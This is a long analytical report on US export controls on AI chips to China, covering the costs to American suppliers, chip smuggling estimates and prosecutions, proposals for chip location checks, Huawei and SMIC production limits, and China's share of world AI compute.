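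More patents do not necessarily mean more capability. Han and colleagues found that Chinese companies in sectors less connected to American technology filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. They call this "reinventing the wheel." A company can patent a replacement that costs more and works less well than the product it used to buy. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research they found led to lasting technological progress.

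The patent data from Liu and colleagues end in 2013, and those from Cao and colleagues and Han and colleagues end in 2021, so none of the three studies measures how Chinese companies responded to the chip and equipment controls of October 2022. Like the 2007 rule, those controls restricted whole classes of products, but the products were much harder to replace. The earlier results suggest that Chinese equipment makers would gain customers and do more research, but they don't show how soon those companies' machines would match foreign ones.

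### The cost to American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues also estimated what the controls cost American companies. They identified 156 publicly traded American suppliers with Chinese customers that the US government put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. They compared each supplier's share price with the price expected from general market movements.

Within 20 trading days of an announcement, the average supplier's shares had fallen 2.5% further than predicted. This drop cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. The total reflects how much investors, in the weeks after each announcement, expected suppliers to lose in the future. It does not measure lost sales, and investors may have been wrong.

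The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to similar American companies that also exported to China. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks charged them more and lent them less. In the three years after a control, the suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they lost in China.

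Companies can also lose business that export controls don't target. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also found that after the US restricted exports to Russia in 2014, the affected companies exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Lawfare calls such losses an "export-control tax" and cites the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which stopped sales everywhere, not only in China.

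Such losses matter most if, as critics argue, they reduce American research. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) says that American companies earn revenue in China and learn from its market, and that forcing them out would give Chinese competitors greater scale. If a company with $10 billion in revenue spent 20% of it on research, its research budget would be $2 billion. Losing 8.6% of its revenue would cut that budget by $172 million if the share spent on research stayed the same.

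Companies do not have to keep that share constant, and the evidence that they cut research is weak. Crosignani and colleagues do not cover research spending in their main results, but they found no significant fall in investment in buildings and equipment. They interpret this as a sign that suppliers made short-term cuts, mainly to staff, without changing their long-term plans. Such companies might well protect their research too.

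Patents also show little sign of broad harm to American companies. Cao and colleagues found no significant change in their patenting in the technical fields that the listings affected, although those that had worked with Chinese inventors patented less. SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford summary of an earlier draft of Han and colleagues' study, reports no detectable link between technological separation and innovation by American companies. Their market value fell, but only half as much as Chinese companies' did.

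However, Bonnet and colleagues cite research by Anwar and colleagues, which found that American suppliers of restricted products became less innovative, while the targeted Chinese companies that depended on American imports became more innovative. Harm to American companies may therefore fall on those that relied most on Chinese sales or partners, and be too small to see in data for a whole industry.

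CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed report. It accepts that the controls cost American companies profits and sales but argues that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is for the United States to give up sales while its allies' companies continue to supply China, because China then advances anyway and American companies lose market share.

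CSIS's reply answers the $130 billion figure well, since a loss of that size could be worth bearing if it preserved a large technological lead. But it also sets a high standard for the controls. The equipment controls did poorly by that standard up to August 2024, when the American share of the Chinese market fell and European and Japanese companies sold China far more machines. The chip controls did better because the most advanced AI chips came from American designers and other countries had no equivalent to sell.

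## Advanced chips China obtains from abroad

From 2022, Chinese companies got Nvidia's AI chips despite the controls by buying versions Nvidia had designed to fit the rules, stocking up before the rules tightened, renting chips in other countries and buying smuggled ones. Legal imports had almost stopped by mid-2026. Washington was approving sales again by then, but Beijing was holding them up.

### Sales below the thresholds

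After the A800, Nvidia sold China the more powerful H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with the October 2022 rule. The H800 had essentially the same processing power as the H100 for AI work, but its link to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. A slower link can slow training, because chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

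In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The companies feared tighter US export controls, which Washington announced two months later. The new rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China, but chips already there stayed in use.

Nvidia began selling their successor, the H20, in China in 2024. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 220,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one H100. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing power, so the total was roughly 1.5 million chips. The conversion understates the H20's value for running trained models, because its memory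 is faster than the H100's.

### How Beijing closed the legal channel

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, according to the Brookings commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). Nvidia expected the April restriction on the chip to cost it $5.5 billion. In July the Commerce Department reversed course and said it would license the chip, and in August President Trump defended the decision by calling the H20 "obsolete".

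Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. They had summoned Nvidia at the end of July to ask whether the chips could be secretly tracked or shut down, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so Brookings is nearly right that it sold none after the reversal. The 15% share that Washington had demanded would come to about $7.5 million.

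The H200 followed a similar course. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China and raised the government's share to 25%. In March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was starting to make H200s for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had sold them none. Trump said China had refused the chips because it wanted to develop its own.

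A Brookings commentary gives several reasons for Beijing's position. Officials want a protected market for Chinese chip designers, and they learned from the H20 episode that Washington could withdraw any chip Chinese companies came to rely on. They may also care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. The commentary's further claim that China no longer needs American chips is hard to accept, because it also reports that Chinese developers would be delighted to have more of them and that a shortage of compute keeps Chinese models months behind.

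Brookings blames American controls for the loss of the Chinese market, but its main historical comparison weakens that argument. In the early 2000s China shut out Visa and Mastercard while it built a domestic payment network, UnionPay, even though the United States had not restricted payment cards. This suggests that Beijing might have protected its chipmakers even without the controls. The timing is better evidence for critics of the controls, because China let its companies import $18 billion of H20s and turned against the chip only after Washington had banned it and then allowed it again.

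### Rented chips in other countries

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Companies including ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly rent chips in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Brookings. Until November 2026 American rules generally permitted such rentals, as long as the customer was not on a blacklist and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

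Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially. That is the upper limit on what China could rent, but renting only 2.4% of it would match the processing power of all the H20s China imported.

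Brookings considers the reported scale of remote use marginal, but Moonshot expects that losing its overseas computing could slow its releases, which suggests that remote use matters more. Better evidence would have to come from the data centres. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

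Rental does have one advantage for Washington over a sale, because the provider can end it. For this reason, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them.

### How many chips smugglers have delivered

Estimates of smuggling are extrapolated from the few cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

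CNAS modeled the trade using uncertain inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with randomly drawn values to see how widely the totals varied. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

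Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chips smuggled into China runs through the end of 2025. It combines two methods, one starting from chips that leave legitimate suppliers and the other from sales inside China. For the first, Epoch AI added up publicly alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

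The estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The true total is then about 190,000 if investigators and journalists find 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they find 25%, and 1.5 million if they find 10%. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found detection rates of 25 and 33%. This assumes that chip smuggling is detected about as often as those crimes. Some estimates of trade-secret theft similarly rely on comparisons with other kinds of wrongdoing.

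The second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Both calculations use some of the same cases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Much of the second method's design also comes from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent either.

The table compares Epoch AI's figures with CNAS's estimate for 2024 and ChinaTalk's extension of that estimate to 2025. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

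| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total. It implies that the average smuggled chip had the processing power of 0.94 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, when smugglers turned to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The 2025 average is about 11 times the processing power of an H20, so smuggling gave Chinese buyers much better chips than Nvidia could legally sell them.

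Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. For buyers paying these prices, the controls worked like a tax of 50 to 100%, compared with the 4.3% that Bonnet and colleagues calculated from trade in whole categories of chips.

Two cases make up 89% of the alleged total, so the estimate would fall sharply if those allegations proved wrong. One involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia later accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none are. If both allegations are true, most smuggled chips arrived through very large purchases, which would weaken FDD's argument that smuggled chips come in batches too small and irregular for big training clusters.

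Trade records provide separate but inconclusive evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because exporters have reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs, while importers can declare the servers in China, where trading in the chips is legal. But two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, if a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia.

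Searches of individual records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It says this is almost certainly an undercount, because it could count only shipments whose documents mentioned the chips.

### Prosecutions and the enforcement agency

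By December 2026 the US Justice Department had brought five cases against 14 defendants over Nvidia equipment bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). They had produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases. The table gives the scale and status of four of the larger or better-documented cases.

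| Case | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees and a broker, United States | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China | Broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026; company co-founder pleaded not guilty; a third defendant at large |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea agreement |
| Nine people, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China | Indictment in August 2026 |
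| Three people, Singapore | $390 million of servers | Fraud charges in February 2025 |

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the Super Micro case. The broker's sentencing is not due until September 2027, and the co-founder's next court date is in May. Courts are therefore unlikely to settle soon how much of the $2.5 billion of equipment, the largest single figure in Epoch AI's estimate, reached China.

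At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged smuggling to China before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips.

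Huang's admission that Nvidia chips were smuggled is more credible because it was against Nvidia's interest, but he did not say how many chips had gone missing. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that the company smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. The Justice Department is also investigating.

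Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy.

Some senators also blamed the government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

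The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is small for the task. CNAS put the bureau's budget at $191 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and supported a White House request to raise it to $313 million. Only part of the bureau's budget pays for enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what the bureau spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

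CNAS expects a larger budget to pay for itself, because several of the known cases could each bring penalties of more than $200 million. But the government would have to collect those penalties, which is doubtful when the defendants are shell companies or live abroad. CNAS also recommends paying people who report violations, as the American financial regulator does. These rewards may be a better use of money, since insiders know about shipments that an inspector would struggle to find.

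### Whether the controls keep chips from the Chinese military

Chinese public bodies publish records of many of their purchases. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. These purchases show how much the military relied on American chips before the export controls of October 2022, but not whether the controls work.

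CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Many went to universities and to private companies that declared no state ownership. It is hard to keep the Entity List up to date with such a large and changing group of small suppliers.

Records show that several universities that do military research have bought restricted chips despite being on the US blacklist. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which studies military aircraft and missiles and has been on the blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). Beihang University, which has close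 ties to the aerospace and defence industries, bought four A800s in April.

Northwestern Polytechnical also rented Nvidia chips from Chinese companies under five contracts. Two of the contracts each provided a server with eight H200s for seven months to train AI models. A third contract required at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-flow simulations.

CNN reported on 19 November that at least six blacklisted Chinese universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

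Procurement records are weaker evidence that China has obtained advanced chips than headlines suggest. A tender shows only what a buyer wants. An award notice adds a supplier and a price, and Chinese law requires the buyer to check beforehand that the supplier can deliver, but the notice does not show that the chips arrived. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that Northwestern Polytechnical's notice confirms neither the delivery of the two H200s nor their origin. Rental contracts rarely specify where the servers are.

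The records also do not prove that anyone smuggled the chips into China. Nvidia sold A800s there legally until late 2023, so Beihang's four may have entered lawfully, but a later transfer to a listed university would need an American licence. A lawful explanation is harder to find for the H200, because Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies under the new licences by mid-May.

Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 per H200. In one case on Epoch AI's list, smuggled H100s sold for about $51,500 each, compared with about $25,000 from the manufacturer. The university's price looks more like a smuggler's, but a small retailer might also charge a lot for an order of two.

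A purchase by a military-linked university does not show that the chips are for military use. One such university bought two H200s for its management school. But the armed forces keep many of their purchases secret, so public records probably miss the most sensitive ones.

Export controls have not stopped institutions with military ties from buying or renting small numbers of advanced chips. A few dozen chips are too few to train a leading AI model, but enough to adapt an existing one or simulate air flow around a wing. The controls are more likely to limit projects that need thousands of chips at once, because large orders are harder to hide.

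### Licences for five countries and checks on a chip's location

Washington used the remote access rule of November 2026 to try to restrict both chip smuggling through third countries and chip rental within them. The rule requires licences for five countries, including Malaysia. Washington had already asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to the Malaysian trade minister (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A licence requirement lets American officials examine the buyer before the chips leave, instead of relying on another government to track them afterwards.

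The rule's data-centre provision also covers centres that start serving Chinese companies after receiving their chips, but it requires a licence only if the seller knows about the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about earlier data-centre deals "contestable", which leaves operators unsure whether rentals they believed to be legal could bring penalties. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

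Brookings objected to controls on third countries five months before the rule came out. It argued that they would do little but isolate American companies, because buyers who face delays and paperwork would eventually turn to Chinese chips. That risk depends on whether China has enough good chips to export, and in 2026 it did not have enough for itself. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, so American cloud companies can keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while Malaysian companies need one. Singapore's government said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

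Regulators cannot tell from a licence where a chip goes after delivery. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls depend on checking this but provide no way to do so. CNAS proposes using software to verify where chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. It therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer does not prove that a chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. But if a chip repeatedly fails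 the test, inspectors know which one to look for and who bought it.

Nvidia opposes building tracking or shutdown functions into its chips because attackers could exploit them. Such functions could also deter foreign buyers. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals for tracking chips, so the proposals had already given Beijing a reason to discourage purchases. A location check is less intrusive than a remote off switch, but buyers may not believe that a chip has only the location check.

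Owners might also tamper with the check. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors use. More ambitious devices, which would measure how much computing a chip has done, are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

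A location check would also fail to detect Chinese companies renting chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were using it to train a model, so Washington would still depend on data centres to report who their customers are.

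## Chips China makes itself and its total computing power

Chinese companies that cannot import enough AI chips can buy domestic ones, mostly Huawei's Ascend processors, which SMIC manufactures. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them, which together will have less than 4% of the processing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output most, and each of its chips is also much slower than Nvidia's.

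### How SMIC prints fine patterns with older machines

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's best deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres and can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. Advanced chips need lines no more than half that far apart.

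SMIC gets around the limit by making each fine layer in several passes, a method called multipatterning. In the simplest version, the factory splits the pattern in two and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. In another, it coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two narrow walls.

Every pass adds deposition, etching and measurement, which take up machine time and cost money, and every step can ruin the chip. Wires that should be separate may touch if the second pattern lands a few nanometres off. If a chip needs 30 extra steps and 99% of chips survive each one, only 74% survive them all (0.99^30). The extra steps also take time. An Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei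 expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Engineers also learn more slowly from mistakes when they wait longer for finished chips.

SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is close to the density of TSMC's 6-nanometre process, according to TrendForce (2025), but half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density through 2030.

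The size of a chip matters as well, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good pieces is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, D is 0.0026 per square millimetre, and a piece of 800 square millimetres made on the same line would work only 12% of the time.

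Huawei seems to have designed its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, around this problem. It uses two pieces of silicon (called dies) of about 400 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, used two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A standard wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so it would produce roughly 14 good large dies or 50 good small ones.

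### Huawei's output in 2026

Those figures give a rough ceiling on the number of processors SMIC could make for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate, and assumes Ascend needs no more than 20,000 of them. At 50 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 12 million dies a year, enough for six million chips. An Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, so six million would equal about three million H100s.

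SMIC keeps its yields secret, and the 35% used here is based on an assumed figure for a phone chip. Huawei also needs the same wafers for its phones, and so does its Chinese rival Cambricon, which wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). But even a third of the ceiling would be two million chips, which is more than Huawei is likely to make, because it cannot get enough memory.

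Epoch AI therefore estimates output from the memory available for each version of the chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
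| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The row for the 910C shows how much Huawei still depends on past purchases. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. Chips made through 2025 would have used 122 million gigabytes, including that loss. After the same rate of loss, the remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each. HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused for another 150,000.

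Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's average chip is almost seven times as powerful as Huawei's, so the total computing power of its chips, equal to that of 23 million H100s, will be about 26 times Huawei's.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast HBM capacity only in December and that turning a memory wafer into a finished Ascend takes five months. Together these assumptions cut the estimate for chips with domestic HBM by three quarters. Without them, Huawei would make 720,000 more chips and reach about 5% of Nvidia's output. However, an earlier Huawei plan was for at most 1.6 million dies in 2026, including inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips, or about 2% of Nvidia's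 output. Huawei is therefore far behind under any plausible assumptions, with Nvidia's lead somewhere between 18-fold and 50-fold.

Some supporters of the controls overstate what such figures show. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's count, a hundredfold increase would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

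### Memory and packaging

To make HBM, a factory thins memory dies to a fraction of a hair's width, stacks them and connects them through thousands of vertical copper-filled holes. A stack works only if every layer does, so if each layer has a 90% chance of working, only 43% of eight-layer stacks (0.9^8) and 28% of 12-layer stacks will work.

CXMT plans to start producing HBM3E, the generation of memory that Nvidia's H200 uses, even though its yields are only 20 to 30% and most stacks fail, according to Hess (2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. A memory maker with foreign competitors would usually wait for better yields. CXMT can go ahead because its customers are so short of memory and because it gains experience even from failed wafers.

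Huawei has adapted its products to its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To answer a question, an AI model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires moving data in and out of memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage and gives it slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. It keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage.

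The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, if it used only Chinese HBM, would produce about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This scenario is deliberately narrow, since Huawei could keep using slower memory or smuggled HBM. But even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

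As China makes more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia's newer chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Nvidia's advantage in total computing power would therefore fall from about 200-fold (73 × 2.7) to about 100-fold (11 × 9).

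Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's limits through packaging, where China is stronger. Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950, although its transistors will be only about 20% denser. Most of the improvement will therefore have to come from putting more silicon in each package, which means a single faulty part can ruin a more expensive product.

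From 2030 Huawei also wants to stack one layer of processor on another in its Ascend chips. It started in 2026 with phone chips, whose smaller dies have higher yields. If both layers have to work, a 70% yield for each small die means 49% of pairs work. With dies of 800 square millimetres and a 12% yield, only about 1% would. Huawei can avoid some of this waste by testing dies before joining them, but only if its bonding method handles dies one by one.

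Export controls leave this path mostly open. They do not cover the machines that bond wafers or dies together, which come from companies such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% earlier that year. The controls do cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections needed in stacks of three or more layers.

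### Lithography and other foreign machines

Chinese factories have replaced foreign machines fastest where the work is least demanding. Domestic companies supply about 40% of China's market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment, but CSIS thinks these sales probably go mainly to factories that make chips with older processes. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre process, which is about four generations behind those used for Ascend chips.

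An installed machine also needs spare parts and maintenance, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. Fujian Jinhua's memory factory stalled in 2018 when American suppliers withdrew their staff. SMIC has had years to prepare for a similar loss by stocking parts, training its own technicians and finding Chinese suppliers, so a complete cut-off would probably hurt it more slowly. Multipatterning makes SMIC more vulnerable, though, because each wafer passes through the machines more often, which wears them out sooner.

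Chinese scientists have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. According to CSIS, the team consisted of former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If so, China combined hiring, purchase and reverse engineering to get a machine that no company was allowed to sell it. The engineers could supply the tacit knowledge that the Gillis, in their study of stealth fighters, thought was hard to steal.

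A prototype made from salvaged parts does not show that Chinese suppliers can produce the mirrors and light sources themselves, or that the machine can print thousands of wafers a week with few errors. ASML delivered its first extreme ultraviolet research machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass production only around 2019. China should need less time because it knows the approach works and has ASML's machines to study. Epoch AI still does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030.

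### A larger share of a restricted market

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, measured by rated processing power. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would have 50% of the domestic AI chip market in 2026 (CSIS).

Later statements suggest an even larger share. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero" (Tom's Hardware). In the autumn Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both men have an interest in making these claims, since Huang wants Washington to let him sell more and Xu wants customers to see Ascend as the standard. The figures also measure different things, and Huang's zero leaves out smuggled chips.

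Cambricon is leading the shift to domestic servers alongside Huawei, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, according to CSIS.

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even when China has fewer chips than it would have had with open trade. Suppose Chinese buyers get 800,000 foreign chips and 200,000 domestic ones a year. If imports then fall to 200,000 and domestic production doubles to 400,000, the domestic share rises from 20% to 67%, while the total falls from one million to 600,000. China's actual stock of chips has kept growing, but more slowly than the world's. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute shrank even as Huawei took over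 from Nvidia in China (Epoch AI).

Huawei is also looking for buyers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). As long as it cannot meet demand at home, its exports reduce the number of chips available to Chinese customers.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

The best recent estimate is that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derived these shares in October 2026 from customs records and production data. The shares are based on where the chips are, so China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, and the US share includes compute that foreigners rent in America.

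China's share is smaller when counted by ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned more than 70%. Google alone had the equivalent of five million H100s, about a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI).

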